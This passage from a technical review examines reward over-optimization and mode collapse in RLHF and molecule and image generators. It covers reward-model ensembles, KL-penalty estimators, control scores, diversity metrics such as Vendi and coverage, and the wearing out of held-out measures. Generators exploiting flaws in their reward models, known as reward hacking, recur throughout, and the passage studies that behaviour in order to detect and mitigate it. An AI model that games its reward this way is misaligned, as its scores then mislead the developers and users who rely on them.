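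Finding the targets requires some access to the true score, which developers often lack. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tried the method with a single learned reward model, repeated the search for the turning point several times and kept the most cautious result. Another weakness is that standard theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies during training, not for the final one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this with a different update rule.

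### Several judges of the same quality

An exploit that fools one reward model may not fool another. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$. The first takes the mean, the second takes the minimum, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

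$$R=\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_k)-\lambda\,\text{variance}(R_1,\dots,R_k)$$

Suppose a good answer gets 3 from all five judges, while an exploit gets 1 from four of them and 13 from the fifth. The exploit has the higher mean, 3.4, but its minimum is only 1, and with λ = 0.5 the disagreement penalty lowers its score to about −8. If the exploit instead gets 6 from every judge, all three rules rank it above the good answer.

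Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with up to 1.3 billion. In some tests they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. With best-of-n sampling, using the proxies' minimum score or penalizing their disagreement prevented any decline in the gold score up to n = 12,500. Using their mean score did not prevent a decline when labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced the decline, and adding a weak KL penalty eliminated it.

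Judges trained in similar ways also make some of the same mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal found that ensembles of judges with different random seeds in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, performed better than ensembles of judges that differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble beat a single judge. But even the more varied ensemble did not prevent some forms of reward hacking, because all its members made similar errors.

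This conflicts with saving compute, because the ensembles that need the least compute have judges that share the most of their network. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes judges that share everything except their final layers. It also cites a comparison in which giving each judge its own small add-on to the network protected better against reward hacking. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains a single reward model. This model is trained to fit the preference data while giving low scores to the outputs that a policy selects for their high reward, which makes it less likely to overestimate them.

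None of these rules compares one output with another, so the generator can still maximize the combined score by repeating the highest-scoring kind of output. The disagreement penalty might reduce variety, because judges are likely to disagree most about unusual outputs, including good ones. GARDO instead used disagreement to decide which images receive the KL penalty, and added a separate step for diversity.

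### Whether the KL penalty pulls in the right direction

The KL penalty in the training program may not be the one in the formula. No program can sum over every possible text, so training estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied two common estimates, K1 and K3. With $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for the sampled token,

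$$K_1=-\log\rho,\qquad K_3=\rho-1-\log\rho$$

Both estimators give the correct divergence on average, but K3 varies less from sample to sample. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes directly. These two choices can produce very different updates.

If the reference model considered two tokens equally likely and the generator has drifted to 80% and 20%, the correct gradient pushes the more likely token's logit down by 0.22, before multiplication by β. The table compares this with the average push from each method and with what Shah and colleagues observed when training language models on math.

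| Estimate and place | Push back toward the reference model | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.22 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.08 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.30 | Stable |

K1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty on average. In this example, K3 in the reward penalizes the rare token more than the common one, which makes the rare token even rarer. A developer who raises β to protect variety could therefore reduce it further.

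GRPO normally uses K3 in the loss. For each token, K3's gradient equals that of the forward KL divergence, so training does not quite aim at the optimum for the reverse KL divergence. Shah and colleagues got better results with K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B's scores were a relative 6% higher on math tests and 19% higher on science tests outside its training. Llama-3.1-8B's gains were 16% and 4%. Updating on outputs from older versions of the generator made training unstable without a penalty, but the two stable methods steadied it.

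### Early stopping and entropy bonuses

Stopping training early avoids the decline in true reward if developers can tell when that reward peaks. They can't tell from the proxy reward, because it keeps rising after the peak. Moskovitz and colleagues note that repeated human ratings could find the peak but would be expensive. With a composite reward, a single stopping time may be too late for one term and too early for another. Stopping early preserves variety only if training stops before the outputs narrow.

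An entropy bonus rewards variety directly but offers little protection against exploits, because it favors unlikely outputs regardless of quality. Suppose an exploit scores 1 point more than an ordinary answer and is a billion times rarer under the reference model. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the optimal generator produces the exploit about 45,000 times less often than the ordinary answer. If the KL penalty and an entropy bonus each have weight 0.05 instead, it produces the exploit about 0.7 times as often as the ordinary answer.

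### What the safeguards cost in reward

Tightening the KL budget back to the peak of the gold curve lowers proxy reward but not true reward. Tightening it further lowers true reward, but by a smaller proportion than the budget. If the gain in true reward grows with the square root of the divergence, halving the budget reduces that gain by about 29%.

A KL penalty lowers the final gold score more when it is used alone. With noisy labels and a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a KL weight of 0.2 to eliminate the decline, and this noticeably lowered the final gold score. When they took the lowest of five judges' scores or penalized disagreement among the judges, a weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss. Both methods required training and running five reward models instead of one. They caution that taking the lowest score can sometimes be too conservative.

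How well constraints work depends on how accurate their targets are. Moskovitz and colleagues tried targets 10% below and 10% above the ones they had found. The low targets gave faster progress at first but a lower final score. The high targets let the reward terms rise past their useful levels, which also lowered the true score. Finding the targets took ten training runs. A search that adjusted them during a single run of twice the usual length also did well, but the search was easy because there were only two reward terms.

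When the reward is already accurate, a penalty has less exploitation to prevent, and any harm it does to performance is easier to see. Shah and colleagues rewarded correct math answers and found that raising β above 0.05 lowered performance. Early stopping can reduce performance much less in such cases. In the overtraining experiment of Chen, Zheng and colleagues, it would have sacrificed almost no accuracy on a single attempt and avoided the later fall in pass@256.

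## How can one tell whether gains are real and variety has survived?

Averaging the scores of individual outputs cannot reveal mode collapse. A generator asked a thousand times for a prime below 100 gets a perfect average whether it always answers 7 or spreads its answers evenly over all 25 such primes. Developers have to measure the whole set of outputs to detect collapse, and they can detect reward hacking only with a measure of quality that training did not optimize.

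In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) defines the title term as a failure during which every measurement in use looks the same as it would in a healthy system. In mode collapse, one of the examples, the reward rises, the KL divergence settles, and each output scores well. Bajaj also cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

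Bajaj calls blindness to a failure incidental if an available measurement would expose the failure, and structural if none would. By that definition, blindness to mode collapse is incidental, because anyone who has the outputs can measure their variety. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a bug in TRL, a widely used training library. With one setting, the library miscalculated a correction to GRPO's KL penalty. Loss and reward curves looked normal, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with a published specification.

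### Novelty for the price of one atom

Molecule designers have standard tests for whole sets of outputs, but these tests can also mislead. *Molecular Sets (MOSES)*, a benchmark for molecule generators, measures uniqueness among the first 1,000 and 10,000 valid molecules to detect a generator that keeps producing a few typical molecules. Its novelty score is the share of generated molecules absent from the training set. Another common score uses the Fréchet ChemNet distance (FCD), which compares generated and real molecules much as FID compares images.

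Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, showed that a very simple model can do well on such tests. Their AddCarbon model picks a molecule from the training set, written as a string of letters, and inserts one carbon atom at a random position. It keeps the result if it is valid and not in the training set. For example, ethanol (CCO) could become propanol (CCCO).

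The table gives scores on GuacaMol, another benchmark, from *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper. Higher scores are better in every row. The LSTM and the variational autoencoder are neural networks that learned to generate molecules.

| Measure | Random copies of training molecules | LSTM | Variational autoencoder | AddCarbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.870 | 1.000 |
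| Uniqueness | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Novelty | 0.000 | 0.912 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| Match with real chemical properties | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| FCD score | 0.929 | 0.913 | 0.863 | 0.871 |

*GuacaMol* (2018) includes the random copies on purpose, as an upper limit for two of the scores that compare distributions. AddCarbon stays close to that limit because it changes so little, and it gets a perfect novelty score because the test checks only for exact matches.

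AddCarbon has not collapsed, since its outputs are about as varied as the training set, but it doesn't explore. Measuring each output's similarity to its nearest neighbor in the training set would reveal this. Renz and colleagues recommend checking how much probability a generator assigns to real molecules it has never seen. AddCarbon assigns none to any molecule more than one carbon away from its nearest training example. This test would also penalize a generator that had dropped whole families of molecules. It is harder to interpret after reward training, which is supposed to move the generator away from typical molecules.

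For generators that optimize a score, GuacaMol uses a different baseline, the highest-scoring molecules already in the dataset. A generator that can't beat them does no better than a search of the dataset.

### Two control scores

Renz and colleagues also tested whether generators exploit the model that scores their molecules. They used data on which molecules act on each of three proteins and split each dataset in half. They then trained random forests, which are collections of decision trees, on these halves. A molecule's score is the share of trees that classify it as active.

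The generators optimized the score of a forest trained on the first half of the data. A second forest, trained on the same half with a different random seed, gave a model control score, and a third, trained on the second half, gave a data control score. If a molecule is really active, all three scores should be high.

Three generators searched for high-scoring molecules ten times per protein. One mutated and recombined molecules, another searched a learned map of chemical space, and the third, an LSTM, repeatedly trained on its own best outputs. In every case the optimized score rose further than the control scores. The data control score rose least, and sometimes stalled or fell while the optimized score kept rising. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of the scoring model and its data. They advised stopping the search when the control scores stop rising.

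### Did the scoring models disagree from the start?

This conclusion assumes that the three forests would normally agree about high-scoring molecules. In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) checked that assumption on molecules that no generator had produced. They set aside 10% of each dataset before training the forests. Because few of these molecules had high scores, they added close chemical variants until the set was ten times as large.

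The forests' optimization and data control scores already differed by an average of about 0.3 on all three datasets among the molecules with the highest optimization scores. For the protein EGFR, the best held-out molecules had optimization scores between 0.5 and 0.6 but data control scores below 0.2.

Ordinary selection can produce such a gap. Suppose each forest's score is the true activity plus an independent error, and that activity and error are normally distributed with equal variance. Molecules that score 2 points above the mean on one forest will then average only 1 point above it on another. Picking the highest scores favors molecules with errors that raised their scores, even when the molecules come from a catalog.

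Langevin and colleagues then asked whether the initial disagreement was large enough to explain the gap during optimization. For each step t, they predicted the control scores from the optimized scores:

$$P_t(S_{\text{control}})=\sum_s P(S_{\text{control}}\mid S_{\text{opt}}=s)\,P_t(S_{\text{opt}}=s)$$

The first factor comes from the held-out molecules, sorted into 25 ranges by optimization score, and the second is the distribution of scores that the generator reached. From these they computed the interval that should contain 95% of control scores if generation added no new disagreement. The actual control scores never fell below that interval, so weak predictors could account for the whole gap.

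The test seems lenient, because it compares averages over many molecules with an interval wide enough for 95% of individual scores. It also requires held-out molecules that score as high as the generated ones, and for EGFR none scored above about 0.6.

To address this, they built two tasks whose scoring models agreed before generation began. For the protein ALDH1, they chose molecules with a common core, paired similar ones and split each pair between the two halves of the data. For JAK2, one of the original proteins, they doubled the number of trees to 200 and required at least three training molecules in each final branch, so that no rule could be based on a single molecule. The control scores then stayed close to the optimized score throughout the search.

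That result supports Langevin and colleagues' explanation, but they had also changed where the search began. They started from the held-out molecules instead of a random sample of a large chemical database, which Renz and colleagues had used. Starting close to the forests' training data may itself have prevented some of the divergence.

Much of the original warning still holds. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't rule out generators exploiting biases. On small, noisy datasets, several models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about the best molecules, so optimizing any one of them steers the search toward the molecules that model scores highest. A score inflated by a weak predictor misleads a chemist about to synthesize the top candidates as much as one inflated by a generator exploiting biases, and the distinction matters mainly for deciding what to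 fix.

Agreement between scores also didn't guarantee sensible chemistry. On the ALDH1 task, where all three scores rose together, the LSTM still generated molecules with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulfur–sulfur bonds. The three forests used the same kind of chemical features and learned from similar data, so none of them penalized these structures.

Developers can apply the same check to any generator. Before training, they can take ordinary outputs with high proxy scores and record how far a second judge's scores fall below the proxy scores. Only a gap that grows beyond this baseline suggests an effect of training.

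### Counting the effective number of outputs

The Vendi score, one of the measures in the comparison of image methods, turns the similarities within a set into an effective number of different outputs. For n outputs, let K be the table of similarities between every pair, with 1 for identical outputs and 0 for completely different ones. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of K/n, which add up to 1, the score is

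$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\!\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

The table works this out for four outputs.

| Four outputs | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two pairs of duplicates | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Three copies and one different output | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 1.8 |
| Every pair has similarity 1/3 | 0.5, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 | 3.5 |
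| All completely different | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |

Average distance can miss differences that the Vendi score picks up. Two pairs of duplicates have an average distance of 0.67, and so do four outputs in which every pair has similarity 1/3. The Vendi score is 2 in the first case and 3.5 in the second. This is one way GARDO could score higher than plain GRPO on average distance and lower on Vendi score.

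The Vendi score cannot exceed the number of outputs, so comparisons should use sets of equal size. It also has every flaw of the similarity measure it uses, including any tendency to count rewordings as different outputs. Four different pieces of nonsense would also score 4, so the score is useful only alongside a measure of quality or after someone has removed the bad outputs.

Coverage measures how much of a known range the generator reaches. Given m reference examples $r_j$, and a threshold s for counting two outputs as similar, it is

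$$\text{Coverage}=\frac1m\,\#\{j:\ \max_i \mathrm{sim}(y_i,r_j)\ge s\}$$

The generator that always answers 7 covers 4% of the primes below 100. If another generator answers 7 in 976 cases and gives each of the other 24 primes once, its coverage is 100%, but its Vendi score is only about 1.2 when different primes count as completely different. Coverage measures which good outputs a generator can still produce, and the Vendi score measures how evenly it produces them. Measuring coverage requires a list of good outputs, which exists for small puzzles but rarely for stories or images.

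### Quality and variety in one score

Drug designers usually want a short list of good candidates that differ from one another, in case a whole chemical family fails in later tests. *MOLRGEN* (Formont, Darrin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for such a list. In its benchmark, language models design molecules that should bind to a given protein and have other desirable properties, such as being easy to make. The reward is the geometric mean of the scores for each property.

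The ordinary top-k score is the average reward of the best k different molecules among n attempts. The diversity-aware version starts its list with the highest-reward molecule, then repeatedly adds the next best one whose similarity to every molecule already on the list is below a limit $s_{\max}$. If fewer than k molecules qualify, the empty places count as zero. Unlike the scaffold filters used in training, this rule does not change the generator's reward.

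Suppose a model proposes three near-copies with rewards of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, and one quite different molecule with a reward of 0.60. The ordinary top-3 score is the mean of the three highest rewards, 0.88. With a strict similarity limit, only the best near-copy and the different molecule qualify. The empty third place counts as zero, so the score is (0.90 + 0.60 + 0)/3 = 0.50.

Formont and colleagues note that this procedure only approximates the best list. If the top molecule resembles two others that do not resemble each other, choosing it first excludes both. With rewards of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.85, the top-2 score would be 0.45, although a list of the other two would score 0.85.

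The similarity limit can change which model looks best. Among models not trained on the benchmark, Gemma-4 scored highest at limits of 0.3 and above. At stricter limits, ChemDFM-R, a smaller model specialized in chemistry, scored higher.

Formont and colleagues also trained Mistral-Small-4, a model with 128 billion parameters, with GRPO in groups of 4, 8 or 16. The table gives top-k scores without a similarity limit.

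| Model | Best of 16 attempts | Top 16 of 16 | Best of 48 attempts | Top 16 of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Training looks most useful in the "top 16 of 16" column, which counts every attempt and scores invalid molecules and duplicates as zero. A model can therefore improve its score there just by making fewer mistakes. With 48 attempts, the original model produces enough good molecules to fill most of the top 16, so the advantage of the best trained model shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05 and the other two trained models have almost none. A report that gave results for only one number of attempts would hide this change.

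Training also made molecules for the same prompt more alike, especially with larger groups. The model trained in groups of 16 still beat the original at similarity limits of 0.3 and above, but the benefit faded under stricter limits. Training was therefore worthwhile for a chemist who can accept moderately similar candidates.

### What makes a held-out measure useful

The test proteins in this benchmark did not appear in training, but the same docking program, which simulates how a molecule fits a protein, supplied the rewards in both training and testing. New test cases show whether a gain carries over to other requests, but checking whether it depends on a flaw in the scorer requires a different scorer. Formont and colleagues acknowledge that docking scores often differ from laboratory results, so a generator that had learned to exploit the docking program could score well on the test proteins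 too.

A second judge is most useful when it works differently from the first. Retraining the first judge with another random seed exposes only the quirks of that one model, and retraining it on separate data also exposes the quirks of its original dataset. For molecules, the second judge could be a chemist's list of unstable structures or a laboratory test. For text or images, it could be a person, or a program that checks facts or counts objects.

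One such judge is rarely enough, since a real improvement in one property can come with a loss in another. In the 2026 image experiments of Ba and colleagues, people clearly preferred the Pareto-guided images to the original model's, but the Pareto-guided images scored higher less than half the time on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its caption. The method had stopped using CLIP partway through training, so CLIP was an outside check from then on.

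Judged by human votes alone, the result was a clear success, but CLIP scores fell slightly. CLIP scores often don't match human choices, so the decline is weak evidence that the images got worse overall. It may still matter to a user who needs the picture to follow the caption exactly. The joint collapse rate would not detect this conflict, because it counts only images that get worse on every score.

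In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) redesigned several methods for training image generators so that the reward rises faster. Their additional evaluations suggest that the faster gains did not come from more aggressive reward hacking, though they add that this doesn't make the methods robust to a flawed reward.

Lee and colleagues found that the choice of test prompts had hidden a weakness in some earlier methods. The original tests used purely aesthetic rewards, or prompts that required little specific content. When they tested the same methods on prompts that specified particular objects and arrangements, performance dropped sharply.

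A single pair of reward and diversity scores can also mislead, because a method may preserve more variety by learning less. A fairer comparison plots quality against diversity for several checkpoints or penalty strengths, to show which method is more varied at equal quality. DeepMind's three penalty settings give three points on such a curve. A new method that matched the middle setting's success rate of 28% would be an improvement only if its Self-BLEU were below that setting's 79.

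Many papers plot reward against KL divergence instead, which shows how far the generator has drifted but not whether its outputs have become less varied. Some papers omit even that curve. Lee and colleagues, for example, report a score of 0.97 on GenEval's object checks with about a fifth of the training the earlier method needed. They took the earlier method's results from a published graph instead of rerunning it, so they could not compare how far the two models had drifted.

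Human review catches failures that nobody thought to measure. Chemists would reject the LSTM's sulfur chains at a glance, regardless of the control scores. Reviewers need to see randomly chosen outputs, since hand-picked examples hide errors and repetition. They also need to see many at once, because each of 50 answers that compare time to a river may seem fine when read alone. Once a reviewer suspects a pattern, a program can count how often it occurs and check whether outputs containing it receive higher rewards, as OpenAI did with goblins.

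### Why a held-out measure wears out

A measure stops being fully held out when developers use it to decide which run to keep. Suppose a team trains 20 generators whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the held-out score has an independent error of the same size. The best-looking run will score about 2.6 points above the average, but only about 1.3 points of that will be real. The rest comes from selecting for lucky errors, as in the example with two random forests. A new measure with its own errors would show the smaller gain.

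Comparing more runs exaggerates the winner's apparent advantage. If all the generators were equally good, the best of 5 would appear 1.2 points better than average, the best of 20 would appear 1.9 better, and the best of 100 would appear 2.5 better. Choosing a penalty weight, a reward formula or a stopping time has the same effect, because each choice favors whatever the measure happens to overrate.

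Testing on more prompts reduces random error but not a judge's consistent biases. If the held-out judge scores glossy images higher, choosing the highest-scoring run tends to select the glossiest one. Diversity measures have the same problem. A team that keeps the run with the most varied embeddings may end up with the one that adds the most irrelevant detail.

Choosing among training runs by a held-out score makes the score less reliable, but not as much as training on it would. Picking one run out of 20 uses the score once, while reinforcement learning uses its reward in thousands of updates. A held-out score can therefore guide a few decisions and remain informative, but the winning run's score is no longer a fair estimate of its quality.

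The usual solution is to keep two measures, one to guide decisions during development and one that the team looks at only after making its final choice. A team that follows the advice to stop when control scores level off is using those scores during development, so it needs another measure to evaluate the final molecules.

Test material can also leak into training data. Bajaj points out that a model trained on benchmark questions gets better benchmark scores, and that the usual training curves don't distinguish this from real progress. Test questions written after the training data was collected avoid the problem, though they can leak into later training data once published.

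Reserving data for a control model leaves less for the model that guides the search, which matters most when data is scarce. The EGFR dataset contained 842 molecules, of which only 40 were active. Giving half of the active molecules to the control model leaves about 20 for the guiding model. Langevin and colleagues object to Renz and colleagues' advice partly for this reason, since a weaker scoring model worsens the original disagreement between the models.
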